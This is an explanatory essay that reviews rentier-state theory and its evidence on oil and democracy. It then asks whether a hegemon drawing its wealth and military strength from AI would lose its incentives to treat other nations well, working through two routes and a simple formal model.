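# Rentier-State Theory and the Foreign Policy of an AI-Rich Hegemon

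## What is a rentier state?

Rentier-state theory is an account, mostly from political science, of how governments behave when they live off income that their own people did little to produce. Oil revenue is the standard example. According to the theory, a government with enough oil money does not need to tax its citizens, which makes it less accountable to them. Scholars of the Middle East developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to explain why rich states such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not become democracies. Others have since applied it to countries as different as Venezuela, Gabon and Indonesia.

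### Rent

In economics, rent is income above what it costs to produce a good, and it usually comes from controlling something scarce. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to pump and ship, including wages, equipment and an ordinary return to investors, the other $60 is rent. A baker could not keep a margin like that for long, because other bakers would undercut him. The owner of an oil field with low production costs faces much less of this competition, since nobody can build another field like it.

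The $60 has little to do with effort. If the price falls to $40, the rent halves to $30, though the crews at the well work as hard as before. A field where pumping costs $65 yields only $5 of rent at the original price. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Hazem Beblawi (1987), an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, starts from Adam Smith's similar point that wages and profits help to cause high prices, while high rent is an effect of them. He adds that economists use the word "rent" without moral judgment and that every economy contains some rent.

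Governments collect oil rent through royalties, taxes on oil companies, or the profits of a company they own. Scholars of rentier states count taxes on oil companies as rent, however governments label them in the budget, because ordinary citizens do not pay them.

### From Mahdavy to Beblawi and Luciani

Lenin used "rentier state" as an insult for European powers that lived off interest on their loans to other governments. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), traces the modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments."

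Beblawi tightened the definition in a 1987 volume that he edited with Giacomo Luciani. His first condition, that rents predominate in the economy, is looser than the others because he left it as a matter of judgment instead of setting a number.

In a rentier state, the rent must come from foreigners. Beblawi thought this crucial because rent from abroad can sustain a country with hardly any productive economy of its own. When a landlord collects rent from tenants in the same country, money only moves within that country, and the tenants have to be productive to pay it.

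In a rentier state, only a few people generate the rent, while the majority only distribute or spend it. A country that lives off tourism therefore doesn't qualify if most of its people work for the money, even if foreigners pay a lot to visit its beaches. The government must also be the main recipient of the rent. Beblawi thought this followed from the small number of people who generate it, because whoever controls such a concentrated source of wealth will either take political power or lose the wealth to those who hold power.

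The Arab oil states of the 1980s fit this definition closely. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of their workers. Luciani drew a similar distinction between "production" states, which rely on a working domestic economy, and "allocation" states, which hand out income from abroad.

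The description still fits much of the region. Ziad Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (Harvard's Belfer Center, May 2026) that oil provides 90 percent of the Iraqi state's income. The Iraqi government employs about 40 percent of the workforce at twice the private sector's pay, which Daoud regards as a clumsy way of sharing out the oil money. Taxes in the Gulf monarchies raise less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies.

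A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its people. A petrostate is a state whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 percent of its GDP. Most of the famous cases are both, but the first term describes a state's budget and the second its economy. Norway's fuel exports were about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, which makes it a petrostate, yet Norwegians pay heavy taxes. Egypt is closer to a rentier state than a petrostate. Beblawi called it "semi-rentier" because so much of its income came from Suez Canal fees, foreign aid and money that workers abroad sent home, as well as some oil.

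### The bargain between ruler and taxpayer

Mahdavy and Beblawi both concluded that external rents free a government from the need to raise taxes, and so from much of the need to account for itself. That conclusion depends on an older story about where parliaments came from.

Mick Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, explains why rulers in early modern western Europe came to share power with taxpayers. War was a constant threat, and a ruler who could not pay for an army might lose his kingdom. Taking taxes by force worked badly because people resisted and collectors with the power to seize goods kept a good share for themselves. The main taxpayers paid more readily if they had an assembly that voted the taxes and influenced how the ruler spent them. They also watched for waste and were more willing to pay extra in an emergency.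 The ruler gave up some power in return for a larger and steadier income.

Both sides could gain. In Moore's example, English merchants vote money for a navy that can push their Dutch rivals out of North America. If the navy succeeds, the merchants trade more and the Crown collects more in trade taxes. A ruler in this position also has a reason to want his subjects to prosper, since richer subjects pay more tax.

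Moore argues that kings shared power with merchants, instead of forcing more money out of them, because merchants could leave. A London trader who exported Flemish cloth could move to Amsterdam or Antwerp if the king of England treated him badly. Peasants could not take their fields with them, so rulers found coercion more attractive where wealth lay in farming. Bates and Lien (1985) turned this idea into a formal model in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In the model, a government seeking revenue may defer to the policy wishes of the people whose assets it wants to tax, and those people may get better terms the more easily they can move their assets. Taxpayers have leverage because the ruler needs their money and they can withhold it. Oil income weakens that leverage by reducing the ruler's need for taxes.

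*No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that events in England happened in nearly the opposite order from the one the model describes. Thirteenth-century kings commanded towns and counties to send representatives to Parliament with full powers to bind the people at home. Sending them was a duty long before anyone thought of it as a right, and it was expensive, since a community might have to pay a knight twice his daily military wage to attend. The Crown could impose this duty because it was already strong enough to tax the nobility. In France, where subjects had enough independence to bargain hard over taxes, representation never became the organizing principle of national government.

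If Boucoyannis is right, taxation contributed to the rise of parliaments, but not because needy kings bargained for revenue. On her account, the state was already collecting taxes when demands for rights came, and nobles who had to pay had a reason to organize and set limits on the Crown. A government that never taxes its powerful subjects gives them no such reason. Rentier-state theory can rest on that weaker claim, though it loses the idea that rulers traded seats in parliament for money.

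### How oil money weakens accountability

The case studies of oil states tended to combine several explanations. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated them so that he could test them. Three of these explanations matter most for what follows.

The "taxation effect" reverses the old bargain of taxes for representation. A government with enough oil revenue taxes its people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to ask how their money is spent and are less likely to demand representation.

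Under the "spending effect," people may well have complaints, and the government pays to quiet them. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted the leading families to have a stake in the new state, so the government bought land from them at prices that, as Beblawi notes, bore hardly any relation to the market. Jobs, free services and subsidies served a similar purpose for everyone else. Any authoritarian government can hand out favors, but oil states have unusually large budgets for them.

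In the "repression effect", the government uses its oil money to keep citizens from gaining democracy, which they may want as much as people anywhere. Ross cites research on the Republic of Congo, where the oil boom of the 1990s paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard. The Shah of Iran also spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, but was still overthrown in 1979. Outside powers sometimes add to the effect. Moore points out that wealthy countries, anxious about their oil supply, have given military and political backing to governments with little support at home.

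Ross's own scheme adds two effects. The first is a "group formation effect," in which the government uses its money to keep independent associations and business classes from forming. He groups this with taxation and spending as the "rentier effect." The second, which he treats separately, as he does repression, is a "modernization effect," in which growth from oil may fail to produce the educated, specialized workforce that pushes for democracy elsewhere. These explanations can all be true at once, but whether the evidence supports them is disputed.

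### Two budgets

To illustrate how the taxation effect should work, suppose two states each spend $100 billion a year. The tax state raises $80 billion from taxes on its people and $20 billion from oil. The oil state raises $20 billion from taxes and $80 billion from oil. Each state pays its soldiers, police and civil servants $50 billion in wages.

Now suppose that everyone stops paying taxes. The tax state has $20 billion left, which covers its wage bill for less than five months. It has to negotiate or collect taxes by force, using soldiers it will soon be unable to pay. The oil state still has $80 billion. It can pay every soldier and policeman, spend $30 billion on other things, and wait out the tax strike.

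Borrowing widens the gap between the tax state and the oil state. Lenders to a tax state count on future taxes, so a tax strike frightens them too. An oil state can use its oil as collateral, and Terry Lynn Karl argues in *The Perils of the Petro-State* (1999) that this lets oil governments put off hard choices for longer than other developing countries can. The oil state might cover its missing $20 billion with a loan, without cutting any spending.

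With these budgets, the tax state has more financial reason than the oil state to care whether its people are doing well. If citizens prosper and tax receipts rise by a tenth, the tax state gains $8 billion and the oil state only $2 billion. If instead the price of oil rises from $70 to $77 a barrel while costs stay at $10, the rent on each barrel rises from $60 to $67. The oil state then gains about $9 billion, so its government has more financial reason to follow the oil market than the quality of its schools.

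Real tax strikes on this scale are rare, and Moore warns against assuming that taxpayers will act together even when they stand to gain a good deal. The threat can still matter, because a ruler who knows what a strike would cost has reason to avoid provoking one. A walkout by the oil state's small oil workforce, or a boycott by its foreign customers, would hurt it about as badly as a tax strike hurts the tax state. The oil state therefore has good reason to keep those workers and customers content, and much less reason to worry about everyone else.

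### From citizens to other nations

All of this concerns a government's relationship with its own people, but states also depend on one another for goods, markets, workers, bases and allies. A powerful state that needs these things has a practical reason to keep other states willing to supply them. Even a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set the main terms on which other states deal with it, has usually needed a lot from abroad.

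Artificial intelligence might change that. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable human work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have argued that states and firms with AGI would lose their incentive to invest in people, a danger they call the "intelligence curse." Their argument is mainly about citizens, but one can also ask whether AGI would remove the incentive to invest in foreigners.

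Suppose a hegemon came to draw its wealth and military strength mainly from AI systems under its own jurisdiction, instead of from trade, allies or foreign labor. Would it lose its reasons to treat other nations well, the way Mahdavy and Beblawi thought oil-funded governments lost their reasons to answer to their citizens?

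## Does living off rents make governments less accountable at home?

If oil money does not make a government less accountable to its own citizens, there is little reason to expect AI income to weaken a hegemon's ties to other nations. Political scientists have mostly tested the domestic theory by comparing countries, though some have run experiments on how people react to tax money and oil money. The comparisons support the theory better than the experiments do, but scholars still argue about both.

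### Oil and democracy since 1800

Ross's 2001 article separated the theory's explanations and also gave the theory its first careful statistical test. He compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and measuring its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether states that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later than predicted by their income, Muslim population share, earlier democracy score and membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies.

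Ross found that states that exported more oil were less democratic. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a drop of 0.49 points on the democracy scale. For states as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were in 1995, the model implies a loss of about 1.5 points. The predicted loss is larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people finds a field that exports $10 billion of oil a year, the predicted loss is 0.93 points with an income of $800 per head, and 0.16 points with an income of $8,000. Ross found no such loss from exports of food and other farm goods, which fits the theory, since farming yields little rent and employs many people.

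A comparison like this is misleading if oil states differ from other states in some way that the model leaves out. Kuwait and Portugal have very different histories, and oil may have little to do with why only one of them became a democracy. A common remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, meaning that he could not rule out chance.

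Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that permanent differences between countries had probably misled earlier researchers, whose data also covered too few years. They assembled much longer histories, some going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period up to the 1970s but wrong about the years since about 1980.

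For most of those two centuries, hardly any government could have lived off oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the rent from oil fields outside the West. Governments across the developing world then nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Beblawi's definition requires the government to be the main recipient of the rent, which it often was not before the 1970s.

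Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person are counted as producers, the others became democratic at five times the producers' rate.

Haber and Menaldo had also tracked 53 resource-reliant countries individually. Democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight, while the two rose together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26. Andersen and Ross object that this is like testing a drug without a control group. Many oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

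The size of the effect depends on the date assumed for the change. If it came in 1980, a rise of one standard deviation in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the year that fits the data best, the drop is 4.7 points. That is close to Ross's original 0.49 out of 10, although he measured oil differently. Even with the 1984 date, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation over time in each producer's democracy score after that year.

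The timing is good evidence for rentier-state theory, but not proof, since the effect appeared only once governments were collecting the rent. Andersen and Ross say they cannot show that nationalization was the cause without better data on when each country took control of its oil. The 1970s also brought two huge jumps in the oil price, which could explain the effect instead.

### Autocracies, democracies and the Gulf

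*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, found a negative link between oil and democracy. The link was too large to dismiss, but it varied a good deal between regions.

Most of this effect seems to come from autocracies that stay autocratic. In his 2013 review, Ross noted that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Researchers disagree about how oil affects existing democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring down poor ones. There are too few oil-rich democracies outside the rich world to settle the question.

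Ross also describes research on local governments in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, where oil money, or federal transfers that work like it, helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, the transfers also drew less educated candidates into mayoral races and increased the corruption found in random audits. Rents can therefore protect incumbents even where elections are real, though voters may sometimes reelect a mayor because they like what the money bought.

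Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are much more skeptical. They argue that if oil harms democracy at all, it does so almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia democratized in the late 1990s. They think oil may even have helped new democracies last in some parts of the world.

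Smith and Waldner also suspect survivorship bias, which arises when researchers see only the cases that lasted. Suppose that larger neighbors tended to absorb small monarchies without oil, while those with oil stayed independent. Oil would then look like a cause of autocracy, even if it had only helped existing monarchies survive. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias in the small Gulf states, they no longer find evidence that oil harms democracy.

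Ross's 2001 data give them some support. When he allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula was different, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Andersen and Ross's method removes permanent differences between the Gulf and elsewhere, but it can't rule out that the Gulf monarchies didn't democratize during the wave of the 1980s and 1990s for some reason other than oil.

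There is fairly strong evidence that oil-rich autocracies have lasted longer since the 1970s, but weaker evidence that oil would help any government last longer.

### Do people watch tax money more closely?

None of this shows why oil has this effect. One possible explanation is the taxation effect. When Ross added taxes to his 2001 model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent, as it should if light taxation is part of the explanation. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for the money. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

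Experiments can test this more directly because the researcher controls which kind of money people hear about. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment within a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia. She varied whether people thought of their local government's money as taxes or as a windfall, and separately whether they received information about how the government spent it. She then measured their willingness to monitor the government and act against the politicians in office.

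In the first part of the experiment, people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, as the theory predicts, Paler reported in a talk at the Center for Global Development, *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* But the difference disappeared once people knew how the government was spending the money. They then reacted strongly wherever it came from. Other researchers later reran Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of her eight claims, according to the entry on *Keeping the Public Purse* in FORRT's database of replications. They checked her calculations but did not repeat the experiment on new people.

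The results from Africa were worse for the theory. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) reports identical experiments on large, representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda. The experiments varied whether government money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and measured whether people took action to monitor how the government spent it. A similar experiment involved more than 500 members of the two countries' parliaments. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), found that the source of the money made no difference to demands for accountability. Six further experiments in the same countries, reported in *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), compared aid money with oil money and again found no difference.

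The researchers in Ghana and Uganda suggest two reasons why the source of the government's money might not matter there. Much of the tax is value-added tax, which shops include in the price of goods, so someone buying soap may not notice paying it. People also tend to feel that all government revenue, including oil money, belongs to them, so they don't need to be taxed to care about it.

Alvarado (2024) examined this sense of ownership in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. The experiment kept the budget the same size but varied whether the money came from local taxes or mining fees, and how far people felt it was theirs. People's sense of ownership was easier to change for taxes than for mining fees, but many people were barely aware of the taxes they paid, which kept them from feeling that the money was theirs. Taxes may therefore do little for accountability when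 people don't notice paying them.

The taxation effect therefore appears in some places but not in others, and information about spending may matter more than the source of the money. But these experiments test only half of the theory, whether people make demands. The tax strike in the previous section concerned the other half, whether a government can refuse those demands and still fund itself, which surveys of citizens can't measure. A Ghanaian may be just as angry about wasted oil money as about wasted taxes, and still have less leverage over a government that doesn't need her taxes.

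### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A government that can ignore its people might still decide to treat them well. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in natural resource rents. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each spent the following decades under a single autocrat. Yet deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

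Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, describe two opposing theories of how rulers who live off rents behave. Beblawi and Luciani expected them to buy off the population with jobs and services. Economists with formal models expected them to keep the money, since a ruler with oil gains little from a productive workforce and has reason to fear an educated one. Oman's government at first kept the money, as the economists predicted, but later spent it on jobs and services.

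When oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Oman's ruler, Sultan Said, refused to share the proceeds. In his 1968 budget, he allotted 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that schooling bred rebellion: "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Withholding it did not prevent a revolt, which began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Many who joined had known hunger and resented being poor in a country that was getting rich. By 1968, the revolt's leaders aimed to free all of Oman, and by 1970 they seemed to be winning.

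In July 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed his father, the sultan. Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days. Enrollment rose from 750 pupils in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil paid for both schools and soldiers, so he did not have to choose between them. In 1975, defense and security still took 45 percent of a much larger budget. By 1976, the government had defeated the revolt.

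Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers share their money widely when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. If the rebels only want their region to secede, nationwide spending on services such as schools won't satisfy them, so the ruler is more likely to send the army. Rulers without oil may also want to buy off a revolution, but they often can't afford to do so while also fighting.

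To test this beyond Oman, they compared each country that had faced a serious movement of either kind with a weighted mix of countries that had not. They chose the mix to match the country's record before the threat began, so that a later gap could reasonably be attributed to the threat. The table shows the average difference in secondary school enrollment over the next 15 years, in percentage points.

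| | Movement to take over the central government | Movement to break away |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich states | +15.0 (9 countries) | +0.4, could be chance (4 countries) |
| Other states | −0.5, could be chance (13 countries) | −5.5 (6 countries) |

Fifteen points is a large gain, but nine countries is a small sample. The gains also appear only after left-wing movements. Eibl and Hertog suggest that this is because such movements demand redistribution, which a ruler can provide, but they had too few religious and fascist movements to be sure of the difference. Revolts also don't break out at random, and Britain had unusually strong influence in Oman. Oman is Eibl and Hertog's only detailed case study, so Equatorial Guinea illustrates the puzzle but does less to test their explanation.

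Even if they are right, Qaboos did not become accountable in Mahdavy and Beblawi's sense. Omanis got clinics and schools without gaining the power to vote him out. Oil money makes this easier because it lets a ruler pay for welfare while keeping control of policy, so he has less need to offer a parliament instead. Eibl and Hertog also find that governments used more physical repression after both kinds of threat, whether or not they had oil. The people of Oman did much better than those of Equatorial Guinea because their ruler had reason to fear them and enough money to provide welfare in response.

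### Norway

Norwegians could vote their government out long before the country had oil. Women won the vote on equal terms with men in 1913, and the first big discovery in Norwegian waters came in 1969. By then Norway also had a professional civil service that could tax and supervise the oil companies, and voters who were used to paying taxes and asking what they got for them. Parties, courts and officials were already in place to stop politicians from simply taking the money, as Obiang's circle did in Equatorial Guinea.

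Norway was also rich before it found oil, and Ross's 2001 model predicts little damage in a rich country, so Norway's case alone doesn't show whether its institutions or its wealth protected it. India and Colombia are more useful cases because both were much poorer. *Oil discoveries and democracy* finds that neither became significantly less democratic after its peak of oil discoveries, and that both were already highly democratic by then. On average, countries that went through such a peak ended up 8 percent less democratic than they would otherwise have been.

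The pooled results in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* suggest that a country's wider economic and political institutions matter more than whether it was previously democratic. On that view, Norway's tax offices and civil servants may have protected it as much as its elections did. But a country can't easily build a good tax office during an oil boom, when its rulers have the least need for one.

### When the theory holds

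The best-supported version of rentier-state theory is narrower than the one Mahdavy and Beblawi proposed. Oil income helps an autocracy survive if the government itself collects the rent and nobody else in the country was strong enough to control the money when it arrived. Scholars still dispute how far this applies outside the Gulf. Oil has much less power to turn an established democracy into an autocracy. A government that lives off oil may also still spend generously on its people if it fears them.

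Even scholars who accept that much disagree about why it happens. Ross found no consensus in 2013, and the later experiments have weakened the idea that people don't care about money they didn't pay in. A more plausible explanation is that oil lets a ruler survive losing the people's cooperation. Oil exporters spend more of their income on their militaries, but in Ross's 2001 data this accounted for only about 6 percent of oil's apparent effect. The evidence that oil gives rulers this freedom is therefore mostly indirect, coming from the timing of the nationalizations and from cases like Oman, where Sultan Said didn't need his people's taxes and so could neglect them for years before some took up arms.

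## How does the argument carry over from citizens to other nations?

In their 2025 account of the intelligence curse, Drago and Laine argued that AGI could put many governments in Sultan Said's position. Other writers have applied similar reasoning to foreigners, who can't vote the government out.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Taxes give governments a reason to build schools and roads. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because a good engineer makes them a lot of money and could leave for a competitor.

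AGI would largely remove the financial reason. Once AI systems do nearly all the work, the government can collect its revenue from the companies that own and use them, and a better-educated population adds little to that revenue. Drago and Laine suggest looking for this change in government budgets. By their figures, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If other rich countries came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

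They expect AGI to weaken a government's ties to its citizens more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, but AGI could do both jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives an oil state's rulers some reason to develop other industries. Even the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's government to share its money, might weaken if AI could find rebels early and drones could defeat them.

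*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar case and also cites rentier states as a warning. It considers how AI might replace what citizens contribute to the state through taxes, the security forces and the legal system. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spent heavily on their people even though they didn't need to tax them.

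The evidence from oil states is strongest for autocracies, and it supports a weaker claim than any of these works makes. For the intelligence curse to affect an established democracy, AI would probably have to replace citizens as workers and soldiers, which oil never did. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can protect a country, as they did in Norway.

They say less about foreigners, but their view is bleak. A government might pay its own citizens a basic income out of AI profits, but they doubt it would pay anyone else. It would also have less reason to admit immigrants, whom rich countries accept largely for the work they do. They fear the world could come to resemble "a global caste system based on country of birth."

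### From workers to trading partners

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, a forum post from January 2026, extends the argument to relations between states. Workers lose leverage within a country once its economy can do without their labor. According to the post, AGI could similarly make one nation so much more productive than others that they would have little worth trading for. The leading nation would then gain less from trade and have less reason to maintain the international rules that make it possible.

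The post distinguishes between "maritime" powers, which depend on trade, and "continental" powers, which try to be self-sufficient. A maritime power needs open sea lanes and foreign ports, so it benefits when other countries accept common rules. AGI might make such a country act more like a continental power. The post describes itself as "fairly speculative and likely incomplete or inaccurate." The economics is probably its weakest point, because a country can gain from trade even with partners that are worse at making everything.

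*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already described a similar change as one step in a scenario that ends in a war causing mass death. Robots take over much of mining, farming, manufacturing and defense, while cheap solar power reduces the need for imported energy. Each country comes to treat its relationships with others as more expendable and expects the others to do the same. Because many countries become self-sufficient in this scenario, relations can worsen without any one country dominating the rest. Governments sometimes give up profitable trade for the sake of sovereignty, so the argument can hold even if trade remains valuable, as long as states become able to bear its loss.

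Foreigners also start from a weaker position than citizens. Anton Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Americans who lose their jobs to AI will still have votes, and that their government can tax AI companies on their behalf. A displaced worker in Italy or Japan has no such influence over the US government. In Drago and Laine's terms, American citizens could lose their financial value to the government and still threaten its hold on power. Most foreigners have to rely on what their country can supply or on the harm it can do.

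Leicht thinks these countries could go on getting richer while falling far behind the countries that build the best AI. They would have little to offer those countries and little influence over their actions. That would leave them "subject to the whims and wishes of the powerful," who might happen to treat them well.

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson considers a more extreme case in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. He focuses on middle powers, which have real economic or military weight but no leading AI developer. Davidson argues that the United States currently needs their chips and support to compete with China. Once it has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it might be able to dominate the world without them.

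Both writers think middle powers can still do something about this. Leicht wants them to specialize in things that AI developers will continue to need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, or factories that can turn AI's designs into medicines and robots. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) likewise advises some countries to find a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. This advice assumes that the United States will treat countries better if it needs them, and that AI won't soon replace whatever they specialize in. Leicht concedes that no such advantage is permanent.

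### Two routes

An AI-rich hegemon is a hegemon whose income and military strength come mainly from AI systems under its jurisdiction. There are two ways in which it might come to treat other nations worse. By the direct route, foreigners lose leverage because the hegemon no longer needs what they supply:

1. A hegemon treats other nations well partly because it gains from their cooperation, which they could withdraw.
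2. Its own AI systems will come to provide most of what it now gets from them.
3. Other nations will then have little left to withdraw.
4. Nothing else, such as fear, law or conscience, will fully make up for the lost incentive.
5. The hegemon will therefore treat other nations worse.

By the indirect route, leaders are less accountable at home and so face fewer checks on what they do abroad:

1. Leaders who rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers have to pay some attention to what those citizens want.
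2. Citizens sometimes use this influence to stop leaders from breaking agreements or attacking other countries.
3. AI will provide the money and military strength that leaders used to get from citizens.
4. Nothing else will fully make up for the lost check.
5. Leaders will therefore be freer to treat other nations badly, and some of them will.

The January 2026 post and the *Taxonomy* take the direct route. The indirect route combines points from different works. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI income could free a government from dependence on its citizens. Davidson provides a link to foreign policy. He thinks a democratic United States is more likely to maintain a strong alliance with other democracies, and he gives this as one reason middle powers should want American democracy to survive.

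A country could follow one route without the other. American voters might keep firm control of their government and still want it to drop allies that no longer benefit them. Conversely, a president with an army of robots might be able to ignore voters but still need chips from Taiwan.

The indirect route also depends on what citizens want. If they are tired of war, a leader who can ignore them is more dangerous to other countries. But voters sometimes favor wars, and taxpayers often object to foreign aid. A leader who doesn't need their money could be more generous abroad than they would like.

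The direct route depends heavily on the premise that nothing else will replace the lost incentive. In Oman, fear of a revolt did replace it. States can also fear one another, since many have armies and some have nuclear weapons. In that respect, a foreign country may have more leverage than an ordinary citizen, even if the hegemon doesn't want to buy anything from it.

### Oil states still need customers

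The comparison with oil states has an important flaw. An oil state can ignore its own taxpayers only because foreigners buy its oil, and it would be ruined if they stopped.

The direct route implies that an oil state should try to stay on good terms with its customers. But it may not have to please any particular one, because if one country stops buying, it can usually sell the oil to another. A single buyer therefore has much less leverage than all of them acting together.

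A self-sufficient AI state would not need foreign customers. Its data centers, robots and power plants could supply its own economy and armed forces. Mahdavy and Beblawi would not have called it a rentier state, because its income would be domestic. Domestic rent normally depends on a productive population, but with AGI, machines could do that work.

The hegemon might instead earn much of its AI income by selling to foreigners. That would make it more like an oil state, but it would have more to lose from a quarrel with its customers. Davidson notes that AI companies benefit from selling abroad because a larger market brings more customers and higher prices. So the direct route becomes weaker as AI income becomes more like oil income.

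Evidence from oil states is therefore more useful for testing the indirect route. If their leaders break more promises or start more conflicts than other leaders do, the reason could be that they answer less to taxpayers. Independence from foreigners is an unlikely explanation, since oil states have never had it. Trade theory and the history of dominant powers are better sources of evidence on the direct route.

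### A stake in what other nations produce

Two simple models illustrate how the direct route could work. Both use invented numbers, so the size of their results is not evidence about any real country.

In the first model, a state chooses how much effort, *g*, to spend on treating its partners well. It might keep its markets open to them, for example, or help them in a crisis. Good treatment allows the partners to produce more, but each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before, so their output is *A*√*g*. The state receives a share of this output, *s*, through trade and investment. Good treatment also averts harm worth *h*√*g*, such as attacks or a decision by the partners to side with a rival. Each unit of effort costs *c*. The state chooses *g* to maximize

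(*sA* + *h*)√*g* − *cg*

The benefit of a little more effort is (*sA* + *h*)/(2√*g*), which shrinks as *g* grows. The state does best by adding effort until this benefit has fallen to *c*, the cost. Solving for *g* gives

*g*\* = ((*sA* + *h*)/2*c*)²

The table shows the result when *A* is 100 and *c* is 10.

| Situation | Share *s* | Harm averted *h* | Effort *g*\* | Partners' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
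| The state gets a fifth of its partners' output | 0.2 | 10 | 2.25 | 150 |
| The state gets none of it | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 50 |
| The state gets none of it but has more to fear | 0 | 30 | 2.25 | 150 |

When the state loses its share, its total stake in treating the partners well (*sA* + *h*) falls from 30 to 10. Its effort falls to a ninth of its former level because effort is proportional to the square of the stake. The partners' output falls to a third of its former level. A different assumption about how quickly the benefits of effort diminish would change the size of this drop but not its direction.

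The share *s* corresponds to what McGuire and Olson (1996) call an "encompassing" stake in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They imagine a bandit leader who holds a territory and can collect from it every year. He gains by limiting what he takes and paying for public goods, because he gets part of whatever his subjects produce. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, contrasts him with "roving bandits," whose competing thefts leave people with no reason to produce much. Both the population and the bandits can be better off when one bandit settles down.

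A hegemon doesn't rule its trading partners, but if it gets a fifth of what they produce, it has a weaker version of the settled bandit's reason to help them prosper. This could be true even if it imported very little. McGuire and Olson also show that a ruling majority with a large enough share of a society's market income will stop taking from the rest and provide an ideal level of public goods. By analogy, if Americans owned a large share of the factories and companies in other countries, their government might still care whether those countries prospered.

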